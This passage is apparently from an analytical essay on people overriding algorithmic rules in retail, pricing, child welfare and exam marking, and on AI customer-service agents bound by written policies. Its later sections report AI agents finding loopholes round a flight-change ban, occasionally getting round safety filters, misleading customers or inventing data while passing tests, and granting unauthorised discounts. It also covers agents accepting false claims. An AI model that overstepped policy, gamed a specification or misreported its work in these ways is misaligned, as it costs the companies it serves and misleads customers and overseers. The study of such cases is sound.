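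In practice, people leave most cases to the system, so a test that makes them judge every case is a poor guide to how well they use an override. They can also choose the wrong cases to override. A manager who overrides the system only for friends, for example, overrides it in cases where the rule was right. The best evidence comes from letting staff choose their overrides as usual, then carrying out some and blocking others at random, so that both groups consist of cases the staff selected.

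### Car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested overrides in this way at an American retailer of replacement car parts. Its software used car registrations, weather and sales history to pick out slow-selling parts that each store should stop stocking. The merchants, who decide what the stores carry, rejected more than half of its recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

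The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market. The overall result was negative because the great majority of parts were mature or in decline.

The software had no sales history for a new part, but the merchants could ask a supplier. Owners usually take cars under warranty to dealers, who buy parts from the manufacturers, so manufacturers know which parts are failing before the retailer does. Merchants told the researchers that they had such conversations with suppliers all the time. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from interviews, and the experiment did not vary whether a merchant had talked to anyone.

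A newer experiment at a car-parts chain gave a more favourable result. Profit was 4.92% higher on average when merchants could adjust the demand forecast that the stocking software used (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). Like the bank's loan officers, the merchants changed an input, but the company had invited them to. The software still calculated how much stock each store should hold.

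This might suggest that people do better when they correct the information a system uses than when they reject its decisions. The two experiments cannot establish that, because they also differed in the software and the merchants' task.

The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues shows where merchants' adjustments to the forecasts helped. It covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who adjusted the forecasts for about four in five established products. The table gives the average squared error of the forecasts.

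| Products | Software alone | With merchants' adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Higher-margin half | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower-margin half | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The increase for the lower-margin half could be due to chance. About 97% of the net gain in profit came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before, and the adjustments reduced profit on some of the low earners. The company would have lost almost no profit if the merchants had left most of the range alone.

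### Why a well-informed adjustment can still do harm

Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the software's error and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The second term is the variance of the merchant's own adjustments. The third is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. The adjustments reduce the total variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½σ²(η). At the retailer, the adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the software's error of −2,065, so the total variance fell by about 1,768.

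Suppose the software's forecast is always off by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half, and the merchant moves each forecast by 10 units. If the direction is right, the squared error falls from 100 to 0. If it is wrong, the error doubles to 20 and the squared error rises to 400. Here *g* is 100 and *l* is 300, so the merchant must get the direction right more than 75% of the time (*p* > 0.75). If the merchant moves each forecast by only 5 units, the squared error becomes 25 or 225, and the break-even point falls to 62.5%. A merchant who is right 70% of the time would therefore reduce the average squared error with 5-unit changes but increase it with 10-unit changes.

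Squared error penalises large mistakes heavily, but a business might not give them so much weight. Kesavan and colleagues found that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. Still, the example helps explain why such adjustments have a mediocre record overall, even though the people making them often know something useful. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, particularly when the change was large.

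### Discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Each category manager follows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can replace the algorithm's discount with a larger one. The managers know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they set the same discount in every country.

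*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, which employed three of the four researchers. In both, the company let category managers propose discounts as usual, then blocked the proposals for a random selection of products.

To limit the commercial risk, the first experiment tested only overrides that seemed likely to do badly. The company predicted how each override would change the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price, ranked the overrides by that prediction, and tested the worse half. This experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The second lasted 13 days and covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. Managers' discounts applied to about 7% of product-country combinations. The table shows what happened to products when the company blocked a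 proposed discount.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted worse half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment: predicted better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% gain is less dramatic than it looks because it was measured against a small total profit. At the managers' prices, losses on some products in the first experiment offset profits on others. The second experiment tested the same kind of override, and the gain from blocking it was too small to distinguish from chance.

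The more useful result is the difference between the two halves in the second experiment. Blocking the category managers' better overrides cost the company about a third of the profit on those products. Blocking every override had no clear effect on profit, so the average alone could hide the managers' contribution. The company could have identified the better overrides beforehand, since it made the ranking before it knew the results.

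Huelden and colleagues believe that safety limits kept the algorithm from choosing the better override prices itself, even though its own forecasts favoured them. For example, Zalando limits how far the algorithm can move a price in a week, in case a forecast is badly wrong, but a category manager can exceed that limit. If they are right, a manager can sometimes improve on the algorithm without having better information, by recognising that a precaution is unnecessary in a particular case. The researchers did not test this explanation, and two weeks is a short time to judge discounts that may be meant to clear stock by the end of a season.

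### Markdowns at Zara

In a 2008 pilot in two countries, pricing software increased the clothing retailer Zara's revenue from clearance sales by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software elsewhere but left the final decision to the manager responsible for each country. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined how those managers responded to its recommendations.

In the winter 2010 sales, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices, while managers of franchise countries accepted 46.4%. Both groups went below the recommended price more often than above it, and they often cut prices that the software would have left unchanged.

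They seem to have kept to an older rule of thumb. Before they had the software, managers divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales, and marked a product down if it would not sell out before the end of the sale. They also merged price categories so that they had fewer prices to set. The software's prices were meant to bring in the most revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Suppose a store could sell 60 of its 100 remaining coats at €50, or all 100 at €25. The higher price brings in €3,000 and the lower one €2,500, but managers can notice 40 unsold coats much more easily than €500 in lost revenue.

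The managers' choices fitted this account. They were more likely to reject a price when the stock would take longer to run out. In countries with Zara's own stores, they also rejected more prices when there were more to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to reject fewer when there were more to set, leaving the extra work to the software.

Zara changed what its managers saw on the screen instead of ordering them to comply. It first added a revenue measure, which made no significant difference. Later it added a reference point so that managers could tell whether the figure was good or bad. Together, the two changes raised acceptance among franchises by 9.5 percentage points, and overall revenue rose too.

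Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers departed from the recommendations but did not measure what each departure cost. Judging by the pilot, the departures probably lost money on average. Some managers may still have been right, for instance about a local event that was missing from the software's data.

### Risk scores that were wrong

A fault in a child-welfare program let researchers see whether staff followed a score less often when it was wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the program labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

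Some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated part of its scores from an incorrect family history. The displayed score was usually right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the program should have displayed. Its data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the program was introduced.

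Workers investigated 66% of all reports the program labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had mislabelled. They were better at noticing risks the program had underrated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with underrated scores received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same band.

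The workers never saw the correct score, so they could not have been reacting to it. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct family history in the county's records, which they knew how to read because they had learned to decide without the program. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the program was introduced would do as well. They also suggest that an explanation beside each score might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they did not need to check the records.

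The workers took some account of the program. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the program was introduced to 71% afterwards. But they only partly corrected its mistakes. Except in the highest band, they investigated reports with exaggerated scores about as often as reports with correct ones. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot separate the effect of the records from that of the workers' training or the supervisors' approval.

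### Exam marks just below a pass

Teachers who raise a mark to a pass also depart from a rule, usually without permission. New York pupils have to pass statewide exams, the Regents Examinations, to graduate from high school. The important cut-offs were 55 and 65 out of 100. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, and in maths and science they had to re-mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64.

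*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) estimates that between 2004 and 2010 teachers in New York City inflated more than 40% of the main-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below the cut-off. In 2011 the state stopped schools from re-marking papers just below the cut-off, and the inflation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools began marking the papers.

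Dee and colleagues used the timing of these reforms to estimate how a raised mark affected a pupil. It increased the chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. They think that the pupils who gained were mostly those close to dropping out, and that stronger pupils lost because, having passed, they did not go back and learn the basic material properly.

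The break-even formula cannot show whether this was worthwhile until somebody decides how many advanced diplomas one ordinary diploma is worth. Some schools inflated about a quarter of their borderline marks and others almost 60%, so a pupil's chances depended partly on the school. Every graduate also lost out if employers came to trust the diploma less, but the researchers could not measure that.

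Results from Sweden are more favourable. In *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests*, Diamond and Persson (2016) found that teachers raised the maths scores of pupils who had "a bad test day", but did not favour pupils by sex or immigrant status. Diamond and Persson also report that the pupils whose scores teachers raised got better grades later, were more likely to finish school and start college, and were less likely to have a child in their teens. According to Dee and colleagues' summary, these pupils also stayed in education for an extra half-year to a year.

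Swedish teachers who knew a pupil's usual work had information the test lacked, so some of the scores they raised were probably better measures of ability than the originals. Diamond and Persson think a higher grade helps pupils indirectly, by changing what they and their later teachers believe about their ability, which encourages effort. It may also win a pupil a college place that would otherwise have gone to somebody else, and a study of the pupils who benefited would count that gain but not the other person's loss.

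### Information, incentives and feedback

The departures that worked best came from people with private information, meaning relevant facts that the system did not have. The benefit depends on how much those facts add to the data the system already has. The car-parts merchants presumably knew their suppliers just as well when a part was ten years old, but by then the software had ten years of sales data to use.

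Incentives affect which cases people choose for departing from the rule. The bank's loan officers earned bonuses for lending, not for repayment, and the loans they got approved by retrying applications defaulted more often. Nurses short of time may bypass a barcode scan whether or not they have information the scanner lacks, and medication errors are more common when such workarounds are used. But good incentives are not enough. Zara's managers earned more when revenue rose, yet they still cut prices too readily. In New York, Dee and colleagues found that neither performance pay nor pressure on schools explained the inflated marks. They concluded that teachers wanted to help their pupils, apparently including some they ended up holding back.

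Those teachers saw the pupil pass but may never have connected the raised mark with the pupil not taking an advanced course. Such feedback arrives late or not at all. A typical caseworker in the Polish job centres changed only one or two profiles a year, and so had almost no chance to learn which overrides were right. Zara's experience suggests that feedback also has to be easy to interpret, since the revenue figure had no significant effect until managers had something to compare it with.

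The evidence on these three conditions is weaker than the evidence on average profits. The closest to a test is the 2025 car-parts experiment, in which Kesavan and colleagues used a product's margin as a proxy for the merchant's motivation, its newness for the opportunity to add something, and its supplier's size for ability. Adjustments raised profit more for high-margin products, new products and products from large suppliers. But the researchers could not assign these characteristics at random, and high-margin products differ from low-margin ones in other ways besides the attention merchants give them.

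Whether people do better than the rule also depends on which rule they are compared with. Columbia Business School's *dealing data* describes a company whose sales staff set prices locally. Researchers calculated, but did not test in a trial, that central prices tailored to each market could have earned up to 27% more than the staff's prices did. This means that an override that beats a crude rule can lose to a better one, so an organisation that improves its software has to measure its overrides again.

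A retailer can cheaply test whether departures from the rule do better by continuing to block a small random share of them. A hospital or a child-welfare agency can't block a warning from an experienced nurse or call worker to see what happens. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise note that they could not ethically have run their own study as a randomised trial.

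## AI agents that must follow a company's written policy

Researchers who test AI customer-service agents can repeat a case as often as they like because software simulates the customer, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same patient twice to see whether the nurse or the computer was right. In these tests, a language model does the clerk's job. The company gives it a policy written in ordinary prose, much like one for a new employee, and software tools for reading and changing records. A request to change a flight goes roughly as follows.

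1. The customer explains in a chat what they want and why.
2. The agent uses a tool to look up the booking.
3. The agent compares the booking and the request with the policy.
4. The agent refuses, passes the customer to a person, or calls another tool to change the booking.
5. The tool makes the change, unless its own code contains a check that blocks it.

Some tools enforce the company's rules themselves, such as one that rejects any change to a delivered order. Others, such as one that cancels any booking it receives, leave the agent to apply the rules. The agent then has considerable discretion, whether or not the company intended this, and unlike a scoring formula, it can take the customer's explanation into account.

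The best-known test of such agents is τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) of the software company Sierra. After each conversation, a program checks whether the database records match how they should look if the agent handled the request properly. In 2024 even the best agents completed fewer than half the tasks. When given each retail task eight times, they succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. A successor, τ²-bench, followed in 2025.

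### A ban with a way round it

The airline policy in τ²-bench contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." It also allows every passenger, including those in basic economy, to change cabin "without changing the flights". The test writers expected the agent to refuse when a basic economy passenger asked for a different flight.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, often looked for another way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the document in which the company reported its tests of the model, describes two routes:

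- **Upgrade, then change.** The agent moved the passenger from basic economy to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed. It then changed the flight, since the ban covered only basic economy. Sometimes it moved the passenger back down afterwards.
- **Cancel and rebook.** The agent cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the passenger wanted, on the reasoning that this was not a "modification".

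The model looked for loopholes without being told to, as did versions from different stages of its training. Anthropic wrote that empathy appeared to drive the behaviour. When a simulated customer needed to change flights after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". This is evidence that the model took the customer's loss into account, but it does not establish that sympathy caused the decision. A model trained to be helpful might also look for a way to grant a cheerful customer's request.

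The loopholes lowered the model's score because the scoring counted only a refusal as correct. Opus 4.5 completed 70.1% of the original airline tasks and 87.8% of a version that Anthropic had corrected. Anthropic had also fixed other faults in the tasks, so the difference of 17.7 percentage points does not measure the effect of the loopholes alone. An older model, Claude Opus 4.1, gained 14.9 points on the same corrected version.

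Anthropic then changed the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, including indirect ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model had been filling in what the airline had left unstated more than ignoring the airline's wishes. Anthropic gave no figures for how often the model had used the loopholes before the change.

The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on τ-bench. Anthropic did report a related behaviour after monitoring its own use of the model, which occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, which is also the usual reason human staff use workarounds.

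### Whether the agent helped or cheated

In its launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The company was advertising a product, so its praise should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic also conceded that in other contexts a clever path round a constraint could count as "reward hacking", in which a model games a specification in pursuit of its training reward.

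Zvi, who had no such commercial interest, defended the model in *Claude Opus 4.5*. He argued that an agent may use whatever the rules allow unless the company has told it to obey their spirit or to maximise short-term profit. Human airline staff had done the same for him in the same situation, and he was glad they did. He said a company that dislikes the result should "fix the rule."

A basic economy ticket is cheap partly because the passenger gives up the right to change it. Letting passengers upgrade later, when they need to change a flight, can reduce the airline's revenue even though each of them pays the difference in fare. Suppose a basic ticket costs £100 and a flexible one £160, and 100 travellers want flexibility but only ten will end up needing it. If they all buy flexible tickets, the airline earns an extra £6,000. If they all know that an agent will upgrade them later for £60,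 they can buy basic tickets and only ten of them will ever pay the difference, so the airline earns an extra £600. If the agent also moves those ten back to basic economy and refunds the £60, the airline earns nothing extra.

A helpful employee who does this twice a year costs the airline very little, but an AI agent that handles every conversation can do it for everyone who asks, and customers exchange tips just as warehouse workers do. The upgrade route is close to gaming on the customer's behalf, judged by the same questions used to sort the refrigerator sales. The records are true and each step seems to follow the policy, but the customer cheaply gets what the airline meant to sell.

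The case of the passenger whose relative has died is less certain. An airline might well want an exception for bereavement. But few passengers ask to change a booking without a good reason, so a rule against changes is surely meant to cover people who have one, and a sympathetic request is not automatically a case the rule fits badly. The airline in the simulation was fictional, so nobody could ask it what it wanted.

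Zvi and Anthropic's safety researchers disagree only about what an agent should do in a case the company did not anticipate. Zvi accepts that an agent should obey an explicit instruction to follow the spirit of the rules, and the test with clearer wording suggests that Opus 4.5 would.

### An audit of the policy

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined whether the tests penalized agents for faults in the policy. Cao, who works at the travel technology company Amadeus, defined a loophole as a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the written policy. The word "modification" has the open texture that Hart described, and an agent cannot ask a colleague how the airline usually interprets it.

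Cao began the audit before looking at any results, going through the policy clause by clause with AI assistance. For each clause, Cao asked whether it covered the situation, whether it settled the borderline cases, whether it was clear how it combined with other clauses, and whether it depended on an unstated assumption. Cao then reviewed the tasks that agents had failed, and counted a task as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause that was ambiguous or incomplete and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision.

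Cao sorted the loopholes into five kinds.

| Kind | The gap | Example from the airline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | No clause covers the situation | Whether cancelling and rebooking gets round the ban on changes |
| Silent on edge | A clause covers the subject but not a borderline case | Whether a delayed passenger who keeps the booking can have compensation |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory instructions | None in the final count |
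| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on something the policy does not define | When the "last 24 hrs" for free cancellation begins |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear alone, but not whether they can follow one another | Whether an upgrade lifts the ban on changing flights |

In the only candidate for "conflicting clauses", no reading of the policy could justify the task's official answer. That left 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy.

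Three models from 2025 attempted each of the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. Loopholes affected seven airline tasks and no retail tasks. The table gives the models' success rates in the airline tests.

| Model | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |
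| All three | 37% | 51% |

Each model was also less consistent on the affected tasks, sometimes refusing a request in one attempt and granting it in the next. GPT-5, the strongest model on ordinary tasks, did worst on the affected ones. Cao took this as a sign that the tasks were ambiguous and not just difficult, since a stronger model should do better on tasks that are only difficult.

GPT-5 failed one task because the policy was ambiguous. A passenger complained about a delayed flight, and the policy allowed the agent to offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 concluded that it had to change the booking first, so it did, and then issued a certificate for $150, the amount the official answer required. It scored zero because the official answer assumed that the booking would stay the same. None of the 12 attempts at this task succeeded.

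Ambiguity does not explain every failure on the seven tasks. On the two that depended on this compensation clause, seven of Kimi's eight runs failed because of technical errors or missing data. In another task, Mistral twice offered compensation after accepting a customer's false claim to Gold membership. These ordinary mistakes make the 37% look like stronger evidence against the policy than it is. Seven tasks is also a very small sample, and whether a decision is "defensible" is partly a matter of opinion, as Cao acknowledges.

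Other researchers have also found problems with these tests. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks keeps only 26 of the 50. It drops tasks with ambiguous instructions or wrong answer keys, including some whose official answer was to cancel a flight when the policy did not allow it.

### Opposite answers to the same clause

In March 2026 the maintainers of the test released τ³-bench, with corrected tasks and a new set about banking, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. Cao compared the two versions and found that the maintainers had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that the audit had picked out. They changed the simulated customers' instructions or the official answers and left the airline policy unchanged.

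Two of the seven tasks depend on whether a passenger can upgrade and then change flights. In one, the maintainers told the simulated customer to ask for this, and the agent is right to do it. In the other, they told the customer to refuse any upgrade, and the agent should leave the booking alone. Cao described these as opposite answers to the same clause and argued that both tasks, and any later ones, would have been settled by adding one sentence to the policy. It would forbid the agent to suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction "unless the user explicitly requests it".

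The two answers don't really contradict each other, because the customers wanted different things and Cao's own sentence produces both answers. The better criticism is that the maintainers didn't write the rule down, so the next person to write a task, or the next agent to read the policy, still has to guess it. A real airline that adopted Cao's sentence would also give flight changes to passengers who had heard of the trick and refuse them to passengers who had not.

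### Why the shop had no usable loopholes

The retail policy had gaps too. For example, one clause allowed an agent to use the tool for modifying an order "once per order", but it was unclear whether a failed attempt counted. The gap made no difference because a successful change moved the order out of "pending" status, and the tool rejected changes to orders that were not pending.

The airline tools left much more to the agent. According to the policy, they did not check whether a passenger qualified for a cancellation or compensation. Cao compared the two sets of rules and tools as follows.

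| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes in the policy | 15 | 2 |
| Conditional clauses ("if ...") | 24 | 13 |
| Checks built into the tools | 18 | 32 |
| Statuses that block further action | 1 | 4 |
| Tasks affected by a loophole | 7 | 0 |

According to Cao, a loophole becomes usable when the policy is ambiguous and the tools are permissive. These conditions tend to occur together because programmers find it harder to build a complicated policy into the tools. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the two causes because the airline had both the more complicated policy and the weaker checks. Cao notes that separating them would take more policies or an experiment that varied one factor at a time.

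A company might add more checks if weak tools are the problem. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested this in *POLICYGUIDE*, using the model GPT 5.4 on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, of which 24 called for a refusal and 26 for a permitted change. They compared an agent with no guard to one with ToolGuard, a set of coded checks on each change the agent tried to make. A third version used their own system, PolicyGuide, which turns the policy into a flowchart and uses a second model to direct the agent to the next step.

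| Guard | Correct refusals | Correct changes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

The coded checks stopped most of the forbidden changes but halved the share of permitted changes that the agent completed, presumably because they blocked some valid requests too. They did make the agent more consistent: it got 52% of the tasks right in all four attempts, compared with 46% without a guard. PolicyGuide did better than the coded checks on both kinds of task, though its designers ran the comparison. It mainly advises the agent. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but an immediate second attempt can go through.

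### The right result by the wrong procedure

A test that compares databases can also pass an AI agent that misled the customer or skipped a step, as long as the final booking is correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) called this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. The nurses who scanned a spare barcode similarly left an ordinary record.

To find it, they looked again at runs that the original τ-bench scoring had passed. A run counted as clean only if the agent had

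- taken only actions that the policy allowed
- described the policy accurately
- done what it told the customer it had done
- reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered the customer's direct questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one requirement, depending on the model and the kind of task. GPT-5 made most of these judgments by reading the transcripts.

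| Model | Retail, as scored | Retail, clean | Airline, as scored | Airline, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral beats Kimi on the ordinary score, but Kimi beats Mistral when only clean runs count. Reliability fell even more on the clean count. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% cleanly in all four.

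The models made different kinds of mistakes. Most of Kimi's mistakes were misstating or breaking the policy. Mistral often got refund amounts wrong or invented flight details. GPT-5 sometimes failed to do what it had promised a customer.

The requirements treat all violations alike, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does, and the 78% figure does not measure the share of customers who were harmed. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts as well as those of competing models. To check for false positives, the researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tests and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. They did not measure missed violations in the same way, so the real share could be higher.

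Cao's audit found agents that failed even though they had followed a reasonable reading of the policy, and Cao's later check of procedures found some that passed despite breaking it. A company needs to read the conversations as well as the bookings to know which of these errors it has.

### Customers who talk an agent into exceptions

The simulated customers mostly wanted ordinary things, but real ones may deliberately look for an agent's weak points. Anthropic's staff did so when the company let a model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which the company ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name "Claudius", chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

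Customers got discount codes from Claudius just by asking, and it then let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned whether a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made sense when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

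Unlike systems that will not deviate from their rules, Claudius had the authority to make exceptions, and it usually made one when a customer wanted it. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports a second phase in which the company used newer models and gave Claudius a manager. The manager was another AI agent, Seymour Cash, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part.

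Discounts fell under the new manager, Cash, but Anthropic thought that the shop might have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A supervisor with the same blind spots as the clerk is a poor check, as is a reviewer who sees only the till's record. Some of the fall in discounts may have happened because Anthropic had improved its instructions to Claudius and its staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

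A simple procedure helped more. Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both were realistic. The procedure could not stop Claudius from accepting false claims. During a vote on a name for the new manager, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this, then announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

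These customers were AI company employees playing tricks for fun, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often customers would succeed at an ordinary shop. But the same weakness appeared in the airline test, where Mistral accepted the false claim of Gold membership even though it could have looked the membership up. Customers also have more reason to lie for a free flight than for a tungsten cube.

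### Who pays for an agent's mistake

When an agent grants an exception the company does not allow, somebody has to pay for it. Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a milder version of this problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot suggested that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Its message, which the law firm Lerners quotes, gave him 90 days to apply and linked to the airline's actual policy, under which nobody could claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt did not open the link, and Air Canada refused the refund.

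Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation* reports that the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had asked for $880. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, he received $650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare.

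A tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong rule on its website, even though the airline had published the correct one a click away, because customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. An airline whose AI agent makes the right booking but invents the refund terms would have a similar problem, and a test that checks only the booking would not detect it.

The decision is a limited guide to AI agents. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court, and other tribunals and courts are free to disagree. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as a small extension of earlier law on companies' liability for tools they had programmed in advance. The chatbot had also only described a policy and had not rebooked anyone, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether an airline can undo a flight change that its agent has already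 made.

Moffatt asked the chatbot an honest question, believed the answer and spent money because of it. A passenger who gets compensation by pretending to have Gold membership has not relied on the airline's mistake in the same way, since he knows he does not qualify. The airline would at least have evidence of the lie, because the chat log would contain his claim and the database his real membership, whereas the appliance shop could not tell from its till whether the refrigerator had ever had a dent.

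## What workarounds do to a system, and how to provide for exceptions

When the appliance shop's clerk enters a dented refrigerator as "used", the sale goes through but the false entry stays in the shop's records. Suppose the shop sells 50 used refrigerators a year at £150 each, and clerks sell another 50 dented new ones as "used" at £300 each. The owner's annual report then lists 100 used refrigerators at an average price of £225. An owner who priced next year's used stock from that average would ask £75 too much for each one. The report also doesn't show that the 10% discount limit ever caused a problem, so the owner has no reason to change it.

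### How a misleading entry spreads

Some workarounds put the wrong person's name in the record. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (Röder, 2014) reports interviews with doctors at a hospital who let students and nurses use their passwords to print data or write letters. Anyone who later checked who had opened a patient's file would find the doctor's name.

Other entries hide a fault from the people who could correct it. So many Dutch supermarket managers picked a category at random for their helpdesk questions that counting the questions by category would reveal little about what the stores struggled with, and would not show that the categories were wrong. The Polish ministry could not count homeless applicants from its questionnaire because caseworkers had ticked other boxes for them.

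An entry made in one department can also cause trouble in another. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms for Restructuring and Redesigning Organizations* (Wolf, Bartelheimer and Beverungen, 2020) describes a media company whose personnel department recorded people who moved between the group's legal entities as "leavers". The central IT department received the notice, permanently deleted the person's account, and often found out much later that the person still worked for the group. IT staff then adopted a workaround, deactivating leavers' accounts instead of deleting them. The personnel department's entries were accurate, because in law the employees had left. If an accurate entry can mislead colleagues this badly, a deliberately false one probably can too.

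People who learn that a record is unreliable may stop using it. In Röder's interviews, retailers and supply chain consultants described suppliers who slanted their forecasts in favour of their own distribution. The retailers stopped trusting these figures and based their orders on their own unofficial forecasts.

False entries also affect later calculations. At the bank whose loan officers retried rejected applications, the ratings on file understated the risk of the retried loans, so a forecast of losses based on those ratings would be too low.

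### When the owner tightens the rule

Suppose the shop's owner notices the false entries and programs the till to require a returns number for every "used" item. The clerk can no longer sell dented stock that way, but also can't sell a used refrigerator that the shop bought from a house clearance, which has no number because nobody returned it. If clerks start inventing numbers, the returns records become unreliable too.

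The history of American truck logs comes closest to this full sequence. Paper logs were easy to falsify, and the government replaced most of them with electronic devices. These did not suit old engines and gave delayed drivers a reason to speed.

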